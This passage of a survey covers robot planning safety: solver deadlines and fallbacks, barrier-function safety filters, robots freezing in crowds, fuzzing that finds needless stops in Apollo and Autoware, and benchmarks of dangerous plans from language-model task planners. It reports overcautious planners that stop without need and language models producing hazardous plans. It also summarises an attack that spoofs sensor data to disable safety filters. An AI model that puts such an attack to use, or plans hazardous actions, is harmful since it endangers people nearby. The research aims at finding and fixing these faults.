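The typical solve was fast enough, but the longest took 57 control periods. The limit stopped 11.9% of solves early, and the resulting solutions did not always satisfy the car's dynamics. In a separate set of runs, the predicted next state was off by less than 1 mm in the median stopped solve but by 15.5 m in the worst. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore ran the chosen command through the vehicle model and used the resulting state. This guarantees that the movement is physically possible, but not that it is a good choice.

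Even so, stopping the solver early did little measurable harm. Across 40 scenarios, a 30 ms limit cut off 55% of solves, but average compliance with safety and traffic rules stayed within 0.14 percentage points of recorded human driving.

A low 99th-percentile delay can also be misleading. At 60 steps a second, a controller that is late 1% of the time misses a deadline every 1.7 seconds on average. If the delays were independent, two in a row would happen about every three minutes, but difficult situations usually last longer than one step, so consecutive misses are probably more frequent. In *Structured Residual Dynamics Augmented Predictive Control for Indirect Drone-Ball Manipulation* (2026), the 99th percentile met the deadline, yet some trials ended because of two consecutive late commands.

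Solver time is only part of a predictive controller's delay. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) describes a controller whose solver never took more than 2.8 ms. Its full control loop, which also reads sensors and sends commands, exceeded the 10 ms period in 100 of 12,588 cycles and once took 44 ms.

### Better starting guesses and fallback plans

Consecutive plans overlap, so a controller can start each search from the previous plan shifted forward by one step. This warm start usually reduces the number of iterations, but it can also keep the robot in the same local minimum. In the swerving example, a search that starts from a plan close to the obstacle's centre returns to the centre, while one that starts 30 cm to one side finds the detour. Trying several starting guesses and keeping the best valid plan helps, but takes more time or processors.

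Reusing old solutions doesn't always save time. *CacheMPC* (2026) stores earlier solutions for a four-legged robot and checks whether one is good enough for the current situation. On a real Unitree Go2, the version with this check was slower than the ordinary solver because it rejected most of the stored solutions and had to solve the problem anyway.

Soft constraints keep many optimisation problems feasible by penalising violations instead of forbidding them. Hajieghrary and colleagues penalise safety violations most heavily, followed by violations of traffic rules, comfort and efficiency, while steering and acceleration limits remain hard constraints. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so small violations are barely penalised. If each metre of violation lowers the rest of the objective by 2 units and the penalty is 100·s², with s in metres, the optimal violation is 1 cm.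 With a penalty of 100·s, it would be zero. They chose the squared form because it made their solver more reliable. Their controller relaxed its collision constraint, which includes a safety margin, on 2.5% of steps.

If the solver still has no answer, the robot needs a fallback. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that repeating the last command is unsafe in general. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) recommends stopping the robot and warns against continuing the old plan, which ignores anything that has changed since it was computed. For cars, *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes computing a stopping trajectory on a separate controller, so that one is available if the main solver times out.

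Robots can depend heavily on their fallbacks. In a 45-second trotting test of CacheMPC with very tight deadlines, the controller missed 56 deadlines and used the fallback for 23.4% of its control steps.

### How a safety filter changes a command

A safety filter checks commands from any planner or policy just before the robot carries them out. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter replaces the proposed command u₀ with the closest command u that satisfies

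ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

Here x is the robot's state and ḣ is how fast h changes. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly the filter lets it approach.

Suppose a robot must stay 0.2 m from a wall. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 0.2. With α = 1 per second, the allowed approach speed in metres per second is

v ≤ d − 0.2

If the planner commands 0.5 m/s, the filter does not change it at a distance of 1 m, where the limit is 0.8 m/s. At 0.5 m, the filter reduces the speed to 0.3 m/s. The robot keeps slowing down and never gets closer than 0.2 m.

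Now suppose the sensor reads 0.3 m too far. The filter then allows

v ≤ (d + 0.3) − 0.2 = d + 0.1

This limit is still 0.1 m/s when the robot touches the wall. Starting 1 m away, the robot hits the wall after 2.8 seconds, even though the filter has enforced its rule at every moment.

An engineer who knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 m can subtract another 0.3 m from every reading. The robot then stays at least 0.2 m away in the worst case, but keeps 0.5 m away when the sensor is accurate. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) notes that such guarantees depend on choosing the right error bound.

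### Filters that trust false measurements

An attacker can produce the same kind of error deliberately. *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes an attack that uses false sensor data to shift the robot's estimated state towards the middle of the safe region, so that the filter accepts dangerous commands. The attacker must know the robot's dynamics, the safe region and the software that estimates the state. In *Data-Driven and Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) removed this requirement by learning a model from the estimator's inputs and outputs. In their example, an inverted pendulum left its safe region despite the filter.

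Some newer filters take uncertainty into account. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent moving objects by many possible positions instead of a single estimate. They tested the method in simulation and on a real underwater robot. The method addresses noisy and incomplete measurements, which is a different problem from an attacker making a false estimate look certain.

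### Filters that ask too much of the motors

The wall example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can instead brake at no more than 1 m/s², then at 3 m/s and 3.2 m from the wall it satisfies the filter's rule exactly but needs 4.5 m to stop. Halving α would make the filter intervene at 6.2 m, early enough to stop, but the robot would drive more slowly near walls.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, argues that many safety claims are made without this check. A function based only on distance is a candidate barrier, and is valid only if the motors can satisfy the filter's condition everywhere in the claimed safe region. Kim points out that researchers often demonstrate filters on models in which the robot stops as soon as its command is zero. Such robots are easy to keep safe around fixed obstacles, so the demonstrations provide little evidence that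 the filters would work on drones or cars. Kim warns that aggressive settings, which let a robot approach obstacles quickly, can require more braking than its motors can deliver.

Rahmadiansah (2026), in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, tested a safety filter on a simulated drone with limited acceleration. Without the filter, the drone went as far as 1.594 m inside the zones it had to avoid. With the filter, it stayed just outside them. However, the proof that the drone stays outside holds only while the problem the filter solves has a solution, and the study found that there may be no solution when the drone's available acceleration is too low.

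Engineers have to decide what a robot does when its safety filter has no solution. The robots in *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026) stop, but stopping does not guarantee safety if another robot is still approaching. *Geometric Acceleration Obstacles* (2026) switches to a filter that penalises violations of the safety conditions instead of forbidding them.

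*Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) builds the motors' range and rate limits into the safety filter. The filter can relax the safety condition when necessary, but never the motor limits, so its optimisation problem had a solution at all 74,590 control steps of a racing test. Because the safety condition can be relaxed and the barrier is a learned approximation, a solution at every step does not guarantee that the robot avoids every collision.

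## Planners that stop or give way without need

Stopping is a common fallback when a solver or safety filter finds no solution. Some planners also stop when there is a safe way forward, because they mispredict how people will move or because a harmless object triggers a stopping rule. A needless stop is usually less dangerous than a collision, but it can block a road or lead to a rear-end crash.

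### Why robots freeze in crowds

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied what they call the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a robot is driving along a corridor 3 m wide and needs a gap of 0.8 m, including a safety margin. A person 0.5 m wide is walking towards it, centred 0.5 m from the left wall. The planner predicts that the person will walk straight on, but the standard deviation of the predicted sideways position grows by 0.2 m every second. The planner avoids any space the person could occupy within two standard deviations of the predicted position. If the two will meet in three seconds, the gap on the right is 1.05 m, which is enough. If they will meet in four seconds, the gap is only 0.65 m, and the planner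 finds no safe path.

When only one person is nearby, the robot can wait and plan again, because its prediction of that person's path becomes more certain as they get closer. In a busy corridor, waiting doesn't remove the uncertainty, because there is always someone else four seconds away whose path is still hard to predict. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this an uncertainty explosion.

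Trautman and Krause found that uncertainty has little to do with the problem, so more certain predictions would not solve it. Suppose the planner is certain where everyone will walk, and two people approach side by side, 1 m and 2 m from the left wall. They leave 0.75 m beside each wall and 0.5 m between them, so the robot still lacks the 0.8 m gap it needs. Both people would probably move over a little, and if each moved 10 cm to the left, the gap on the right would be 0.85 m. The planner misses this solution because it predicts each person's path as if the robot were not there.

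### Counting on people to make room

The proposed remedy is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. In Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, the probability of a set of paths is proportional to

p(robot's path) · p(path of person 1) · … · p(path of person n) · ψ

Each p describes where the robot or a person would probably go alone. The term ψ makes a set of paths less likely if any two of them come close together. For every pair and every moment, it contains the factor

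1 − α·e^(−d/(2h²))

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 1, the factor is 0 if the two collide and close to 1 if they are far apart. The planner looks for the most probable set of paths, moves the robot one step along its own path in that set, then repeats the calculation with new observations. In the corridor, a set in which both people move over slightly can be more probable than one in which everybody walks straight on.

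Trautman and colleagues tested several planners on a wheeled robot that had to cross 6 m of a university cafeteria at lunchtime, among 5 to 30 people. They completed 488 runs over about three months. At close to one person per square metre, their best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that only reacts to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

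For safety, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people moved. People in crowds hardly noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it roughly the shape of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A planner that relies on people to make room can cause a collision if they haven't seen the robot.

In later work, *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* also concludes that robots need a model of how people and robots avoid each other jointly, but *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* argues that hand-written functions based on distance, such as ψ, describe only simple interactions and fail in complex crowds. *Frozone* (2020) instead steers the robot away from places where it is likely to freeze. This lowered freezing rates compared with existing methods, but the paper acknowledges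 that no robot using the method can avoid freezing altogether unless people cooperate.

### How a harmless object can stop a car

Self-driving software usually plans in three layers. A route planner picks the roads, a behaviour planner decides when to drive on, stop, yield or change lane, and a local planner computes the exact trajectory. Wan, Shen and colleagues explain in *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) that behaviour planners in industrial systems generally used hand-written rules, partly because safety requirements are hard to enforce in a learned planner.

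One such rule in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, decides whether a lane is wide enough. It adds a buffer of 0.4 m to every stationary object beside the car's path and compares the remaining space with the car's width, 2.11 m. Suppose two cardboard boxes stand just outside a lane 2.7 m wide, one on each side. The remaining space is

2.7 − 2 · 0.4 = 1.9 m

so the software treats the empty lane as blocked, and on a single-lane road the car stops permanently. The boxes don't have to touch the lane. The rule still blocks it if their distances from the lane edges add up to less than 21 cm. In a lane wider than 2.91 m, boxes outside the lane can't trigger the rule.

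Here the car has enough room and fails because of the rule, unlike the arm planners that could not get past five boxes.

### How PlanFuzz searches for needless stops

Wan and colleagues built a fuzzer, PlanFuzz, to find such faults automatically. A fuzzer tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, and it needs a way to recognise a failure. This is easy for a collision but harder for a needless stop, since stopping is often correct.

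PlanFuzz uses "planning invariants", each of which specifies a driving situation, limits on the surrounding objects and the behaviour that should not change. For example, a car following a lane should keep driving if all stationary objects are outside the lane, all other vehicles are behind the car or keeping to other lanes, and no pedestrian is on the road or heading towards it. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook, and covered eight situations, including intersections, lane changes and parking.

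The search works like this:

1. Take a moment from a simulated drive in which the car behaves normally.
2. Add objects at random, then move any that break the invariant's limits to permitted positions.
3. Run the behaviour planner and measure how close it came to the unwanted decision.
4. Keep the most promising arrangements, change and combine them, and repeat.

The third step is necessary because the planner's decision alone gives the search little guidance. The car keeps driving whether a pair of boxes leaves 2.6 m of space or 2.2 m, but 2.2 m is closer to the 2.11 m limit. PlanFuzz measures how close the planner is to stopping at the comparisons in its code that lead to a stop.

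In tests that started from situations known to lead to faults, PlanFuzz took an average of 46 seconds to find each one. Without the distance measurements it took 208 seconds, and without the step that moves objects to permitted positions it took 165. A standard fuzzer found none of the faults in 24 hours.

### Nine faults in two driving systems

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0, another open-source system. They gave the planners the true positions of all objects, so perception errors could not cause the failures. PlanFuzz found nine faults, and a manual check confirmed all of them. Seven of the faults were in Apollo, and both versions had them.

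| Software | Situation | Harmless object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lane | Car following behind | No lane change |
| Apollo | Passing a parked vehicle | Another object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a parked vehicle | Objects beside the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
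| Apollo | Traffic lights | Pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Bicycles parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop |

At a stop sign, Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that reached the intersection first and waits for them to leave. The fault arises because Apollo can add a bicycle that is up to 5 m from the centre of a lane, so the list can include bicycles parked beside the road, which never leave. Apollo has a time limit for this wait, but it applies only when a single vehicle or bicycle is left on the list.

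Apollo's lane-change rule treats a car as being in the target lane if any part of it is within 2.5 m of that lane's centre. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, a car 2.11 m wide in the middle of the neighbouring lane comes within 2.45 m of that centre. A driver who follows closely, with no intention of changing lanes, can therefore keep Apollo from changing lanes.

Autoware's buffer is 1.2 m, three times Apollo's. In a simulation of the complete driving system, an Autoware car stopped about 10 m before two boxes well outside its lane. It was still there half an hour later, and an inspection of the code confirmed that it would never move.

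Wan and colleagues also tested the Autoware fault with real sensor data. They marked out a lane 3.5 m wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a car along it by hand. When they fed the recordings to Autoware, it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame. The fault is therefore not limited to simulated sensor data, although Autoware was not driving the real car.

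All seven Apollo faults were still in version 6.0, the newest at the time. The paper reports no response from the developers of either system. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) later tested Apollo 7.0 with one other vehicle and no added roadside objects, so its results don't show whether boxes or parked bicycles can still stop the car.

### Stops that nobody planned

Kim and colleagues found many accidental stops in Apollo 7.0. In 20,635 simulated tests, they found 520 failures with 15 causes. Five causes, responsible for 156 failures, always left the car standing still, and two, responsible for 22, always led to a collision. The rest led to a mix of these outcomes or to other failures, such as not completing an emergency stop. Because the search for failures favoured situations likely to cause trouble, these numbers don't show how often Apollo fails in normal traffic.

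One cause, a deadlock at stop signs, led to 48 failures. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign code can remove this wall. If the car computes a new route after its front has crossed the stop line, the program switches to ordinary lane following, so the wall stays in place and the car never moves again.

Apollo's limits on lane changes also caused failures. In one case, Apollo did not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 m apart, over the 3.8 m limit. In 30 other failures, the car stayed behind a stationary vehicle near an intersection, where Apollo forbids lane changes. Apollo's documentation describes a way out, but the program doesn't implement it.

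Robotaxis on public roads have also stopped for no obvious reason. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. It twice called remote staff for help, which made the situation worse. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, but Waymo published no explanation. More recently, Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* reported that a woman spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at an intersection and finally called the police.

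The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes many problems to the company's expansion to 15 US cities, where its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Hively's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) lists sudden stops among the problems passengers have experienced. Neither article describes a deliberate attack.

A robotaxi can also stop for reasons other than a planning error. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that blocked traffic for hours because their batteries had run out in holiday gridlock.

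Robotaxis also sometimes drive on when they should stop. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) describes a car that drove through the bollards to escape. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that in November 2026, a Waymo approached police cars that were holding back traffic on a Californian freeway. The car edged towards a gap, hesitated, and returned to its lane after officers closed the gap. A planner changed only to drive on more readily would do worse in situations like these.

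### Do learned planners stop needlessly too?

A learned planner can become too cautious even without a hand-written 0.4 m buffer, for example if its training punishes collisions heavily and delays only lightly. The clearest evidence comes from robots rather than cars. In the experiments with a simulated person described earlier, a PPO robot froze when the person loitered near a corner. Adding *Frozone* to a collision-avoidance method trained by deep reinforcement learning also reduced freezing, which suggests that learning alone had not solved the problem.

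Wan and colleagues did not test learned driving planners, which they considered experimental in 2022. They suggest that PlanFuzz could search for faults in such planners by using the network's gradients in place of the comparisons in the code. Without such a test, it is unclear whether learned planners are more or less prone to needless stops than planners with hand-written rules.

### Fewer stops or fewer collisions

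Reducing Apollo's buffer from 40 to 29 cm would leave 2.12 m between two boxes at the edges of a 2.7 m lane, just enough for the car. But the buffer also protects against measurement errors. Suppose the error in the measured distance to a box is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A car that aims to pass 40 cm from the box would hit it about once in 32,000 passes, and one that aims for 29 cm about once in 540. Larger errors would cause more collisions, as they did in the shuttle tests by Roberts and colleagues.

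Wan and colleagues discuss this trade-off but do not measure how many collisions a smaller buffer would cause. They suggest making the buffer depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room, but leave the design of such a rule to future work.

Some needless stops can be prevented without accepting more risk. Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine faults they found to overcautious rules or settings, but the ninth is probably a programming error. When Apollo checks whether an object blocks the car's view, it fails to reset its measurements between objects, so two small boxes can count as one very wide obstruction. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes they identified, including the stop-sign deadlock and the lane-change limit. The failures disappeared, and the researchers saw no side effects.

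A planner can also be cautious in one part and unsafe in another. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Apollo reliably detected a stationary car about 20 m ahead and needed only about 6.5 m to stop, but still hit it. The part of the planner that smooths the trajectory for passengers' comfort had prevented Apollo from braking fully.

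## Task planners: symbolic planners and language models

Symbolic task planners work out a robot's steps from formal descriptions that people write, and they make faulty plans when a description leaves something out. Language models can plan without a formal description, but some of the steps they write are impossible or dangerous.

### Warming a potato with a symbolic planner

Suppose a robot has to warm a slice of potato on a plate in a microwave. A symbolic planner needs a list of the robot's possible actions, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A short list for this task might be:

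| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | Door closed, gripper empty | Door open |
| Pick up plate | Plate on counter, gripper empty | Gripper holds plate |
| Put plate in microwave | Gripper holds plate, door open | Plate in microwave, gripper empty |
| Close microwave | Door open, gripper empty | Door closed |
| Start microwave | Door closed, plate in microwave | Potato hot |

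The planner also needs the starting facts and the goal. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is possible only if s contains all its preconditions. The new set of facts is then

(s − facts that a removes) ∪ facts that a adds

The planner searches for a series of actions that makes the potato hot. The plan cannot start with picking up the plate, because the robot would then have no free gripper to open the door. The planner therefore returns the five actions in the order shown in the table.

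Suppose there is a metal spoon in the microwave. The planner returns the same five steps, because starting the microwave has no precondition about metal. The plan is valid under the description, but carrying it out could start a fire. With the precondition "no metal in microwave" and an action for removing objects, the planner would have the robot take the spoon out first, if the starting facts include the spoon and its material.

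A missing action is easier to notice than a missing precondition. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes a planner that failed because its description had no action for starting a microwave. After the failure, a language model searched for the gap and proposed the missing action. A missing precondition does not cause this kind of failure, because it makes plans easier to find. In *Combining Commonsense Reasoning and Knowledge Acquisition to Guide Deep Learning in Robotics* (2022), a robot with a full set of rules found eight plans, all correct. With some rules missing, it found as many as 90, many of them incorrect.

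*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) suggests that experts mark the parts of a domain description that may be incomplete, so that the planner can look for plans likely to work anyway. This helps only with gaps the experts suspect.

### Small additions that slow the search

Unnecessary actions in a domain description can also slow planners down. In *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines*, Vallati and Chrpa (2019) added one useless action to each of five standard planning domains and tested five planners. In one domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the added action removed a ball from the planner's description. No plan that uses this action can deliver all the balls, so the valid plans stayed the same, but the planners wasted time exploring it. One planner, LPG, took 34 times as long on average and solved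 35% fewer problems within the five-minute limit. Slowdowns in the other domains ranged from 1.1 to 12 times.

Adding 10% more objects slowed the planner LPG by 57% in one domain, but the slowdown was usually much smaller. Many planners begin by combining every action with every suitable set of objects. Moving an object from one surface to another involves three objects, so 100 objects allow up to a million combinations and 110 allow up to 1.33 million. Planners discard most of the useless combinations, but this takes time.

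A household robot told to boil potatoes may have information about hundreds of irrelevant objects. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020) uses a neural network to pick out the relevant ones before planning. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) found that even the order of the items in a domain description affects how well planners perform.

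### The same task with a language model

A language model receives the instruction as text, often with lists of objects and possible actions, and writes the steps. For the potato, it might write, "Put the potato in the glass bowl, put the bowl in the microwave, start it, and wait until the potato smells done." This plan fails if the kitchen has no glass bowl, the microwave door is closed, or the robot cannot smell.

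Researchers have seen similar errors in tests. In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave small open models household tasks with several goals. Even with the researchers' own planning method, 53% of the steps named an object that was not on the list of visible objects. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) describes a GPT-4o plan in which a robot carried a sack while collecting leaves. This would have been efficient, but the robot could not do it. Models in that paper also tried to "discover" objects that were already on their list, which was the main cause of failure for the paper's own method on every dataset.

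The largest models now make far fewer planning errors. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new PDDL problems from eight domains and checked every plan with a validation program. GPT-3.5, a much older model, solved none of the problems, while GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three symbolic planners solved 234 when given 30 minutes per problem.

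The language models relied partly on the meanings of words. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems and GPT-5 only 152, whereas renaming does not affect a symbolic planner. Language models also need far more computing power than symbolic planners, so a robot without an internet connection has to use a smaller model, which is more likely to skip preconditions.

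### Valid plans that cause harm

A plan can follow all the stated rules and still be dangerous. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 2,027 everyday tasks with eight kinds of hazard, including fire, falls and water damage. A plan counts as safe only if every action is safe when the robot takes it and the final situation is safe. Pouring cleaner directly onto the floor breaks the first condition, and leaving the stove on after cooking breaks the second.

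Two planners based on GPT-4 produced safe plans for 82% and 83% of the tasks. These percentages include safe plans that do not complete the task, so the share of plans that are both safe and useful could be lower. Unsafe final situations were much more common than unsafe actions.

Huang and colleagues then trained smaller models on pairs of safe and unsafe plans, giving less weight to the steps that the two plans shared. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B produced safe plans for 86% of the tasks, compared with 79% after ordinary further training.

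In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated planning ability from safety more clearly. In one of their tasks, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Putting it on the table achieves the goal but leaves it within the child's reach, whereas putting it in a drawer is safe. The model is told that a child is nearby, but not that this makes the table dangerous. A program then checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether any action triggers a hidden danger condition.

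The full benchmark has 12,279 tasks, and the main comparison used 1,044 that a panel of models had found difficult. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of these, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced valid plans for more than 90% of the tasks. 81% of GPT-5's valid plans were safe, compared with only 48% of Claude's. The danger rates would probably be lower on easier tasks.

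To measure how well a model avoids danger even when its plan is invalid, Zhang and colleagues ran each plan as if every precondition were met. Across 23 models, the results closely followed

share of safe, valid plans ≈ share of valid plans × share of plans that avoid danger

Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. The larger models completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans were valid, so they also produced more plans that were dangerous and that a robot could carry out. About 56% of the plans from a reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 were valid and safe, and 43% were valid and dangerous.

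Irrelevant actions affect language models and symbolic planners differently. When Zhang and colleagues added 2 to 64 irrelevant actions to a task, GPT-5-mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but the share of safe plans fell by 23 percentage points. In Vallati and Chrpa's tests, irrelevant actions slowed the symbolic planners, but their plans remained correct.

### Noticing a hazard without avoiding it

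*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a task much like the potato example. The microwave contains a metal spoon, a metal knife lies on one plate, another plate is metal, and one potato is past its date. The robot must also leave the microwave, stove and tap off. The benchmark has 243 such tasks, with an average of 12 possible hazards each. The models received a complete written description of the scene, so poor vision could not explain their mistakes.

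In a separate test, the models judged whether single actions were safe. The table compares the share of unsafe actions they recognised with the share of tasks they completed safely. The last two columns show the effect of adding written guidelines and examples of safe plans to the prompt, and then of also asking the model to review its plan.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognised | Safe success, basic prompt | With examples and guidelines | With review as well |
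|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 30.6% |

Some of the gap arises because one mistake makes a whole plan unsafe. A model that independently avoided each of 12 hazards 96.4% of the time would produce a safe plan 64% of the time. Only 31% of Claude's plans were safe with the basic prompt, whether or not they completed the task, compared with 72% with all the help. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from not checking for hazards while planning, since the test of single actions included a safety reminder and the basic planning prompt did not.

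Review can also make a planner less useful. GPT-5-mini's plans became safer after review, but its overall success rate fell from 80% to 61%, so it completed fewer tasks safely.

*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when models had to choose a robot's next action in a simulated kitchen. In a test of just 100 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a picture and a written description. It named 92.5% of the hazards but chose the right corrective action for only 60.1%. Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised 76% of appliance misuse cases, such as metal in a microwave, but corrected only 0.7%. The scoring was strict, because the model had to choose one particular action and label it as removing a hazard.

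When Qwen's planner received warnings from a separate copy of the model, its success on appliance misuse rose to 71%. But its success on fire hazards fell from 71% to 44%, and its average over all hazards rose only from 20% to 33%. The warnings can also be wrong, since nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes that had none.

The newest models in these safety benchmarks date from late 2025, so current models may do better. All these tests used ordinary instructions, but Xing and colleagues note that manipulated instructions can also produce harmful plans.

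### What plan checkers catch and miss

Many systems have a language model propose a plan and a separate program check it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that a checker can block every invalid plan, no matter how often the language model makes mistakes. However, the checker can catch only the errors that its own description covers.

Bui and colleagues wrote a checker in about 250 lines of code. It tracks what the robot has found, what it is holding and which containers are open, and it rejects any step whose preconditions are not met. In simulation, the rate of failures from unmet preconditions was 0.27% for their planner with this checker and 4.5% for a language model that wrote the whole plan at once. Each check takes about 0.008 milliseconds.

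On an independent benchmark, however, the checker did not make plans more likely to achieve the right goal. It would also accept the potato plan with the spoon in the microwave, because it requires only that the robot find an appliance before turning it on.

Another checker, CLMASP, uses logical rules to correct a language model's plan. When Huang and colleagues had people judge the results, 12.8% of GPT-4's plans were unsafe after this correction, compared with 16.3% of ordinary GPT-4 plans. Adding safety instructions to the prompt instead of using a checker reduced the figure to 11.6%.

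*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) adds explicit safety rules. If a step breaks one, the language model receives the number of the step and an explanation, then has to correct the plan or abandon the task. A rule against metal in microwaves would catch the spoon only if the robot's software had correctly identified it as metal.

*EMBGuard* (2026) instead trains a small model to judge the physical risk of each action. The model performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could recognise hazards for which nobody had written a rule, but unlike a logical rule, it gives no guarantee.

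| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition checker | Skipped steps, closed containers | Wrong goals, hazards outside its rules |
| Safety rules | Hazards that someone has described | Other hazards, objects with wrong labels |
| Simulator | Steps that fail in the simulated world | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Feasibility model | Steps the robot probably cannot perform | Dangerous steps that it can perform |
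| Learned safety judge | Some hazards without a written rule | Hazards it fails to recognise |

A path planner can serve as a feasibility model by testing whether the arm can reach into the microwave, but it would not flag the spoon as a problem. Simulators have gaps too. Farag and colleagues wrote their own text-based simulator partly because the usual one, AI2-THOR, had trouble representing properties such as "wet" or "expired".

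Language models can also write the description that a symbolic planner uses. This saves work, but the planner then relies on any errors in the description. *LookPlanGraph* found that models treated objects in closed containers as accessible. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) tests such descriptions with several planners and sends errors back to the language model. These tests can reveal faulty syntax or a goal that no plan can reach, but not a missing safety precondition, because the planner can easily find a plan without it.

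Learning the rules from experience has a similar limit. Bui and colleagues automatically recovered 14 of their checker's 16 rules from records of which actions had succeeded or failed in a simulator. If the simulated microwave starts normally with a spoon inside, those records contain no failure from which to learn a rule against microwaving spoons.
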